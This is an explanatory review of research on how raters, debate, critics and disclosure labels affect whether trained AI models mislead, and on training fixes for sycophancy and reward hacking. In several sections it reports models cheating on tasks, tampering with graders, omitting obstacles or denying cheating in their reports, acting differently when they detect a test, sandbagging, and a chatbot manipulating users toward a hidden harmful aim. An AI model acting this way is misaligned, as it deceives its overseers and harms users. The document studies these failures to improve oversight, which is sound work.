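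Training should hold up better if it teaches people to check answers rather than recognise cues. A rater who looks up citations will catch invented ones, whatever tone the model uses. The best example so far is the AI judge in Zhou's experiment, which accepted almost no wrong answers once it had to commit to its own answer first. A procedure like this is harder to evade than a list of warning signs because the model's answer has to match an independent one.

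Misinformation training also teaches people to spot techniques, such as scapegoating and conspiracy theories, that many misleading AI outputs don't use. A coding assistant can pass off unfinished work without them. Raters would need examples of an AI agreeing with a user's mistake, falsely claiming to have checked something, or leaving a failure out of a report. People can learn cues specific to AI, as the frequent ChatGPT users in the study by Russell and colleagues did, but a cue that works on one model may fail on the next.

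These studies also reveal little about expert review. Their participants were mostly members of the public, who judged headlines or short claims. A programmer who reviews code can run it, and a doctor may know that a claim about a drug is wrong. The briefing by Guo and colleagues may be more useful to ordinary users than to specialists if it helps mainly with unfamiliar subjects, but the researchers didn't test anyone who knew the facts.

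None of these experiments trained RLHF raters, so they provide no direct evidence that better-trained raters would lead to a more honest model. To find out, a developer could randomly assign raters to training or no training, fit a separate reward model to each group's choices, and train an otherwise identical model with each reward model. Independent experts would then check both models' outputs against the facts. The developer should repeat the cycle several times, because after one round the trained raters' model might only have dropped the tricks those raters had learned to spot.

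Such a trial would also need to measure how often raters reject good work, because extra suspicion alone can push a model to overjustify, as in the NumPy example.

Even excellent training can't give raters evidence they don't have. A rater trained to notice the missing confirmation in the CUDA log still couldn't tell whether the assistant had skipped CUDA or hidden a failed attempt.

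## Changing the evidence that evaluators see

A developer can give raters better evidence instead of training them to judge differently. OpenAI did this when it added white lines to the robot's scene. In the reading experiment, restoring the story text changed what training rewarded. Many newer designs also add a helper, such as a program that checks quotations or a second AI model that criticises the first. The raters' evidence then depends partly on the helper, so its failures matter too.

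Extra evidence helps an evaluator tell good work from bad only if it tends to differ between the two and the evaluator notices the difference. The output of a small CUDA program meets the first condition, but the opinion of a second assistant that has read the same log doesn't, because that assistant has no more information about the computer than the rater does.

### Citations and checked quotations

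The simplest design has the generator cite its sources, so that the evaluator can open them and compare them with the answer. This fails when people count the citations instead of checking them. *Search Arena* (2025), which analyses people's preferences between AI answers that draw on web searches, found that users favoured answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

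People do pay some attention to sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Random citations may be easier to spot than the irrelevant ones in *Search Arena*, some of which were loosely related to the claim. Participants in *Citations and Trust* also trusted answers with one citation about as much as those with five, so a generator may need only one plausible source to gain their trust.

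Software can do part of the checking. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave AI models a science-fiction story and had them argue about it to judges who couldn't read it. The models marked their quotations, and a program compared each one with the story, labelling it verified if the words matched exactly and unverified otherwise. The judges saw these labels and had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

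This works because the program checks against the story itself, which the generator can't alter. But it checks only whether the words appear there, not whether they support the answer. It would catch the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but not the real fragments that their trained model used to defend wrong answers.

Khan and colleagues used an AI judge to test what the tool contributed. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. AI judges also sometimes accepted quotations labelled unverified, despite their instructions.

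### Debate between two models

Debate gives the evaluator an opponent's reply to the generator's case. The idea dates from 2018, and the best-known test with human judges is by Khan and colleagues. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model, both with access to the full story, each defended one answer for three rounds. They wrote each round at the same time, so neither could see the other's latest argument. The judge then read a transcript of at most 900 words and chose an answer.

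For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, an arrangement called consultancy. The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. Other judges saw only the question and the two answers.

| Help the judge received | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

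Debate helps because the opponent has read the story and has a reason to quote the passage the other side left out. With a single adviser, judges most often went wrong by failing to draw out the quotations that would have exposed a wrong answer. In debates, most mistakes followed weak arguments or badly chosen quotations from the side that was right. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

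The researchers also increased the optimisation pressure by drawing several drafts of each argument and keeping the one that another model, which couldn't see the story, rated most persuasive. AI judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, as the experiments on feedback training would predict, but they became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the side with the right answer gained more. This is the best evidence that changing what evaluators see can make optimising for persuasiveness favour the truth.

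However, the result comes from a favourable setting. The debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and the program could check their quotations against it. Khan and colleagues expect that without checked evidence, a debater could invent an alternative story that the judge could not disprove. Their models had also been trained with RLHF, which tends to make models better at arguing for correct answers, so a model trying to deceive might behave differently.

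Later studies with human judges found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, to 70.1%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and about half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

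The comparison between debate and a single adviser is weaker than those figures suggest. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. If everyone in that group had guessed the second time, its accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could be chance, since the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people.

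*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether debate helped raters check the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Some raters saw two opposing cases for each sentence, each with search results, quotations and reasoning, but neither side could reply to the other. These raters did not do detectably better than raters without help. They could already search the web, so the opposing cases may have told them little that they couldn't find themselves.

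Debate helps AI judges less reliably. In the study by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that AI judges still tend to err by approving bad work. These wrong approvals made up at least 70% of their errors in 14 of 20 conditions.

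Debate can still make an AI judge harder to exploit during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a generator and a critic against each other on maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. The judge remained accurate throughout, unlike in the comparison runs without a critic. The method needs limits on what the generator and critic can do, because otherwise the critic may also learn to exploit the judge.

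### Written critiques

A critique shows the evaluator where to look. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT receives a request and an answer, and comments on particular lines. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a single safe directory, but it checked only how each file's path began. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would pass the check.

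To train the critic, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors then compared several critiques of the code, and OpenAI used RLHF to train the critic on their choices. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could see when a convincing critique had missed it, whereas raters in ordinary RLHF may not know what is wrong with the output.

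CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But AI critics invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and a false one. In signal detection terms, asking a critic for longer lists mostly changes its response bias. Contractors who edited the critic's comments produced critiques about as thorough as the critic's but with fewer invented bugs, which is an improvement in discrimination.

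The critic also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave such a low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic had chosen which answers to send for review, so the difference doesn't measure how much critiques help people see errors. Some reviewers may also have accepted its critiques without checking them.

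McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved ratings, because of the cost. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

OpenAI later deployed a more capable reviewer that can read the whole codebase and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that both abilities help it find serious bugs with fewer false alarms. Running the code provides evidence that wasn't in the generator's answer. By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI.

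The company deliberately let this reviewer miss more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, since developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. It wants comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, any comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false one wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 10 minutes on average (30 − 10 − 10), while one with a 30% chance loses 6 (18 − 10 − 14). Trębacz and colleagues prefer the opposite balance for automated checks during training, where a false alarm doesn't take up anyone's time. A critic that suits one of these uses may therefore not suit the other.

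A helper may share the generator's blind spots, and the risk is real here because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. To check for this, Trębacz and colleagues compared how often authors changed their code after a comment, which was 46% of the time for changes that the AI had written entirely and 53% for human-written changes. The company takes this as a sign that oversight hasn't weakened much.

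That comparison can't reveal bugs that the reviewer doesn't report, and a shared blind spot would matter most for those bugs. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code. But an earlier AI reviewer had found all of these bugs before people confirmed them, so the test left out any that the earlier reviewer missed. Using a different model as reviewer might help, but a test that runs the code is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

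### Labels that expose manipulation as it happens

Checks on quotations and code don't help much when a chatbot gives personal advice, which may mislead through pressure or selective framing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested DISARM, an interface that uses labels to warn users during such conversations instead of training them beforehand.

The 488 participants, all in the United States, rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. They then chose a topic on which they held a weak belief and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot. The chatbot had a harmful aim related to the topic, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use flattery, false scarcity, appeals to authority and other tactics, but had instructions never to reveal its aim.

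All participants talked to the same kind of chatbot, but 238 of them had DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that it could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest message. From then on, a small tag appeared under every manipulative reply. Clicking it highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic, and explained how it might work and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary of the whole conversation was also available.

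| | Without DISARM (250 people) | With DISARM (238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief before | 37.48 | 35.50 |
| Shift towards the chatbot's aim | 15.30 | 3.30 |

DISARM reduced the shift by 12 points, or 78%. After adjusting for topic, the estimated reduction was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). People with DISARM also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less ethical. DISARM had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow the advice. They often kept cooperating, and about 40% of their messages contained no resistance.

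This is strong evidence that accurate labels can protect people from a manipulative chatbot, but the study can't show that they help people tell manipulative advice from honest advice. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so general suspicion would have produced the same result. Smith and colleagues would have needed to include an honest chatbot to see whether people with DISARM still accepted good advice. They also tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so the opening warning alone might account for much of the effect.

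The suspicion may have spread to AI assistants in general. After the researchers revealed the hidden aim to everyone, belief that such assistants have their users' interests at heart had fallen further among people with DISARM than among the others.

### Who writes the labels

DISARM's labels came from the chatbot. Before each reply, it wrote a private plan stating which tactic it would use, if any, and the interface turned the plan into labels. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test disclosure without a detector's errors. A real manipulative system is unlikely to supply such a plan, and it may not have one if it learned to manipulate people through training.

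The researchers also tried to label replies from the text alone, as an outside service would have to. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from about 0.35 to 0.49. An AI classifier's agreement with them was barely better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. The 78% reduction was measured with nearly ideal labels, which nobody yet knows how to produce for an ordinary chatbot.

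A chatbot's developer could use internal records, but it may not want to label its own product as manipulative. An independent service would have less of a conflict of interest but only the conversation to work from. Either way, users would have to trust the labeller and would have little chance of noticing its mistakes.

Those mistakes could matter even if the labeller were fairly good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and a labeller catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It flags 40 manipulative replies and 95 honest ones, so only about 30% of its warnings are right. Users who believe every warning will reject a lot of good advice. The other ten manipulative replies have no label, which users may take as approval.

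A model trained on the approval of users who see labels could also learn to avoid the tactics the labeller recognises. This would be bias substitution again, with the labeller as the flawed judge. DISARM's chatbot backed off when participants resisted, but it didn't learn from one conversation to the next, so the study didn't test whether this happens.

### More material than people read

Evidence helps only if evaluators look at it. An early version of DISARM had a panel that listed every tactic so far, with excerpts. The 12 people who tried it found it overwhelming and rarely used it, so a short summary replaced it.

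The problem is greater for AI agents, which can take dozens of steps to finish a task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent that browses the web and shows every action with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of the participants in those attempts noticed.

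In a second small study, the researchers compared ways to condense the record. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, the worst result, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, the best, although each format came with different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable-looking process is another heuristic cue, and a flowchart makes it more prominent.

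The third study tested an improved interface built around requirements and assumptions with 12 participants. They found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the original display that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but it shows how a clearer display can increase trust without improving judgement.

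Listing assumptions still seems a good idea because it reveals facts that a tidy record of actions can hide. In the aquarium task, the most useful item would have been that the agent had guessed the child's price. But the researchers wrote the lists in the second study by hand, and an agent that writes its own list can leave out the assumption that matters.

### Evidence or another verdict

The study by Jain and colleagues is the clearest test of whether a helper improves people's judgement or replaces it. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict. It was right about 87.7% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average rater. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time.

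The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work. The table splits the results for those 280 sentences by whether the fact-checker's verdict was right, including for raters who never saw the verdict.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no reliable change) |
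| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy on these sentences didn't reliably improve. Quotations, which gave raters something to judge for themselves, helped less when the AI was right but did no detectable harm when it was wrong. They were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

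Deferring to the fact-checker on every sentence would have raised raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 87.7%. But the raters would then have added nothing to its verdicts, and a generator that could fool the fact-checker would have fooled them too. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and groups of raters with search results and quotations judged the rest.

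A developer can use a variation on the swap test to find out which kind of help it has built. It would take items whose answers it knows and reverse the helper's verdict on some of those items, while keeping the quotations and test results the same. If the raters reverse their verdicts too, they have shifted their trust to the helper. If they don't, and they do better than they would without help, the evidence has improved their discrimination.

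The developer would have to repeat the test, because the value of help depends on the raters' skill. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of raters, practice had raised their unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

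## Constraining the model, and the evidence that the model matters

Models behave very differently on the same test, so evaluators and their evidence can't explain everything. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

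Small differences between the best models mean little. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't plausibly account for a gap of 62 percentage points. In the terms of the swap test, that gap came from changing the generator while keeping the evaluator the same.

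The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between how capable a model is and how much it cheats. AISI concludes that how developers train a model, including its alignment training, strongly influences how much it cheats.

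That conclusion is consistent with evaluators being part of the cause, since the developers' training methods include reward models, automatic graders and raters. Gemini 3.8 Flash may cheat often partly because an earlier grader rewarded it for cheating. But these results rule out the narrower view that the only thing that matters is the evaluator judging the current output.

Even a correct verdict may not stop a model from cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 AI agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In experiments that changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, nearly every agent copied it when it was labeled "accepted". Labeling it "rejected" reduced copying, but most agents still copied it.

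### Cheating and deceiving

An agent can cheat on a task without deceiving anyone. Gray Swan's test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If the agent had reported the deletion, it would have misled nobody, but the deletion would have been just as harmful.

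Silence about a shortcut comes closer to deception. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. AISI points out that some models may have misunderstood the rules, so a false denial doesn't prove that a model meant to mislead.

A model can also do well on one measure and worse on the other. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, Astra and the smaller Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. This is the same kind of omission as in the CUDA log. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially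 reduce these omissions.

Instructions are the simplest constraint on a model, but how well they work depends on the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. Strict instructions that listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the rate to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often.

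Models can also mislead without any human judge to please. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, models played simple two-player games in which they could send a message before choosing a move. Nobody told them to deceive, but every model misrepresented its move in some versions of the game, generally more often when doing so would benefit it. The study's definition of deception assumes that the recipient believes the message, so the differences in how often models deceived can't come from how carefully somebody read the messages.

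### When a model behaves differently in tests

A model that acts differently when it detects an evaluation is a harder case for the view that deception is partly the evaluator's failure. In the usual examples, the evaluator misreads an output or lacks a fact about it, but here the evaluator may fully understand every tested output and still reach a false conclusion about the model.

Suppose a coding assistant hides failed installations in 1% of the runs that look like tests and in 20% of the others. An evaluator examines 1,000 test runs, checks the machine after each one, and correctly finds 10 hidden failures. The evaluator then tells users to expect a hidden failure in about one run in 100, when they will get one in five. Neither a more skilled evaluator nor more detailed logs of the same runs would change the count.

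The evidence pipeline still matters, because it determines which runs the evaluator sees. A random sample of real work would reveal the higher rate. But the generator causes the mismatch, and training evaluators to judge outputs better does not correct it.

Training can produce this kind of mismatch. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that a model that can tell alignment training from training on ordinary tasks may learn to follow safety rules only in the first setting. It could then answer questions about the rules correctly but still break them while working on a task.

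A model can detect a test and still misunderstand what it measures. The news site Forkast reports on a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by the evaluation organisation Apollo. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to work out what the test was measuring, it was completely wrong. In those cases, its behaviour in the test was a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour, but not because it had given the evaluators what they wanted.

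A difference between tests and real use may also have an innocent cause. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, asked four Google models whether the instructions in MASK, a test of honesty, looked like ones they might receive in real use. Three of the four rated most kinds of MASK instructions much less plausible than instructions from real applications. Asked to guess the job of the person most likely to write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher. The models might not have considered this without being asked. Still, a model that takes a test for fiction may tell lies it wouldn't tell a real user, and a developer would then overestimate the problem.

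### A penalty for agreement

The most direct constraint is to reward misleading behaviour less during training. Shapira and colleagues proved a covariance theorem that shows when preference training increases sycophancy, and worked out the smallest change that would prevent the increase.

They consider every policy that agrees with a user's false belief no more often than the base model does. Among these, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. Their Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one such policy, and that a developer can get it by running RLHF with a corrected reward:

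corrected reward = r − λ × A

A is 1 if the output agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty applies only to requests that convey a false belief, and its size is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing outputs and m₀ is the same average over its other outputs.

The base model agreed 40% of the time, and agreement earned 0.5 more reward. At β = 2, ordinary RLHF raised agreement to 64%. The ratio m₁/m₀ is e^(0.5 × 2), so λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the reward advantage and keeps agreement at 40%.

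When rewards vary within each group, the required penalty can differ from the gap in mean reward. In another example, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. The gap in mean reward is 0.5, but at β = 0.1 the required penalty is about 0.37. At β = 1, the few corrections that score 5 have enough influence that training already reduces agreement, so the required penalty is zero.

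The penalty lowers the weight of every agreeing output by the same factor, so it changes only the balance between agreeing outputs and corrections. The proportions within each group stay as ordinary RLHF would have set them. For example, if RLHF had taught the model to prefer a clear correction to a rambling one, the model would keep that preference.

However, the guarantee covers only the increase. A base model that agrees with 40% of false beliefs can keep doing so, and the penalty wouldn't remove the habits that Yao and colleagues found in models before preference training.

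The exact version also needs a separate λ for each request, which would take too much computation on a large scale and might not carry over to new requests. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest one λ for all requests that convey a false belief. This keeps sycophancy from rising on average, though it can still rise on some requests if it falls on others.

The larger difficulty is measuring A. A developer could use an AI judge, a small trained classifier, or a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates agreement from the model's internal activations. None is reliable enough to take for granted. A user's belief may be only implicit, and an output can support it through selective framing without agreeing outright. The developer also has to know that the belief is false, or the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right.

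The agreement detector is therefore another evaluator, and training against it can exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their analysis of the penalty is theoretical, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when choosing the best of several drafts. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

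### Training for answers people can check

A developer can also reward a model for making its work easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a large model to solve school maths problems and a much smaller one, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model earned reward for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, but these had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on solutions of both kinds and repeated the process.

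As training continued, people with limited time checked the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's less accurately. Training only for correct answers made solutions harder for people to check. Here too, changing the generator altered how well people judged.

The model trained for checkability gained less accuracy than it could have from training on correctness alone. The method also relied on known answers, because the researchers had to reward correct solutions in one role and wrong ones in the other. Such answers are easy to find in maths, but often not in medical or financial advice.

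Later work still paired a weaker judge with a stronger model. The debate training that reduced reward hacking on maths problems replaced the model that produced wrong solutions with a critic that attacked the generator's solutions. Zhou's experiment suggests also changing the judge's role by making it commit to its own answer first.

Outside maths, a developer would need to decide how much checking material an answer should include. Too large a reward for checkability will produce overjustification, like the long, unwanted confirmation in the NumPy example.

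### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* involves instructing a model to behave badly during training so that it is less likely to behave that way later, when the instruction is gone. Apart from the metaphor, it has little in common with the inoculation that psychologists give people.

Inoculation prompting works on training data that teaches something useful along with something unwanted. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with an added instruction that the model always speaks Spanish. Afterwards, without the instruction, the model answered in capitals but mostly in English. The instruction probably already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

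For sycophancy, a developer could add the instruction "agree with the user even when they are wrong" to training examples that contain flattery, then leave it out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper with the same main title, found that models trained with such instructions learned less unwanted behaviour in four settings, without much loss of useful skills. Instructions that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better.

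The method is attractive when evaluators are unreliable because it doesn't require raters to notice every bad example. But the developer must know what to name in the instruction, and won't write one about hiding failures unless someone suspects that the dataset teaches a model to do this.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to separate bad habits from useful skills. Penalising the cheating that an automatic monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, instead confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a designated set of parameters, which the developers remove after training.

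In the experiments, removing the parameters could prevent cheating, even of kinds the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the task. But the evidence so far comes from small models and simple monitors.

### Where the pressure goes after a correction

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can make another worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with a public reward model and penalized length by subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. At λ = 4, for example, a 200-token answer lost 8 points. They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, training with four random seeds at each value.

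The penalty shortened answers, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes.

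Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Some of it may have a simpler cause, since deleting qualifications is an easy way to shorten an answer. Either way, the corrected model could mislead human evaluators more often than the long-winded one did, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most errors in assertive answers.

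The researchers classify what a correction does by comparing the model trained with it to the model trained without it. They check whether the true reward changed and whether some other misleading cue became more or less common.

| True reward | No other misleading cue shifts | Another misleading cue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Neutral bias substitution |
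| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The length penalty belongs in the bottom right cell.

Developers could easily miss this because of how they usually test corrections. They take a fixed collection of outputs, called the *audit distribution*, and check whether the corrected reward still depends on length. A common correction estimates how strongly the reward rises with length in that collection and subtracts that effect, so the corrected reward automatically passes the test there. But training on the corrected reward produces new outputs, in which length, confidence and quality may be correlated differently.

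Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the audit distribution can always distinguish between successful mitigation, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward. The problem is therefore more than a shortage of good test questions.

For example, an audit collection might contain 1,000 answers, none of which is both very short and falsely certain. Two corrected reward models give identical scores to all 1,000, but one of them also gives a very high score to short, falsely certain answers. Only training with that model will produce many such answers. Any test on the 1,000 answers will give the same result for both models, even if the real quality of each answer is known, because the collection doesn't include the kind of answer they score differently.

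Developers can solve the problem by looking at the outputs a model produces after optimisation and tracking other cues as well as the targeted one. The researchers prove that this is enough to tell the three outcomes apart, both for RLHF with a reward model and for direct preference optimisation. Correcting several biases at once doesn't solve the problem if developers still test on the audit distribution.

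They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting models. The tester should either train each model against the corrected reward or, to avoid training, use that reward to pick the best of several drafts. The tester should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, along with correctness and the usual audit score.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported the evidence needed to certify success. Some of the corrections may have worked, but the published results can't distinguish a bias that was removed from one that moved somewhere else. The researchers also found that people sometimes dismissed signs that a bias had moved as an isolated anomaly, a trade-off with capability, or noise in the judge's scores.

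The recommended test can detect a shift only in the cues the tester chose to measure. If a model stopped padding its answers and began inventing citations, the test might show no change in length, confidence or sycophancy beyond what the developer intended. Measuring correctness would reveal the loss of accuracy but not its cause, and it requires questions with known answers.

The agreement penalty needs the same kind of test. A model that no longer gains by saying "you're right" might instead praise the user's reasoning or answer too vaguely to contradict anyone. If the agreement detector doesn't count these as agreement, the measured rate of sycophancy would be misleadingly low.

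### The difficulty of validating a deception detector

A reliable deception detector would help most when outputs alone don't reveal the problem, as when a model behaves well only in tests. Some proposed detectors read the model's internal activations, and others ask it follow-up questions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers can't yet establish whether such detectors work, because they don't have enough examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

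Smith, Chughtai and Nanda focus on *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, which is much narrower than functional deception. They exclude sycophancy because developers can measure it from behaviour and adjust training, whereas a strategically deceptive model might try to defeat the measurement.

One difficulty is telling a strategy from a habit. One example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may understand that whining misleads its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it is probably following a habit. Likewise, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be reacting to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

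Planned deception and a learned habit that misleads people may have little in common inside a model, so a detector for one may miss the other. That could explain why the detection method in Wen and colleagues' study worked on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code but not on their RLHF model. The first model may have recognised a trigger, while the second may only have learned to write programs that passed easy tests.

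Role-play makes labels uncertain in another way. In one MASK scenario, the model has to play a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with fiction, describing the agent's posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. MASK would label the agent's false assurance dishonest, but the model may have treated the request as acting, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying to the audience. When the researchers told the model it could stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the character.

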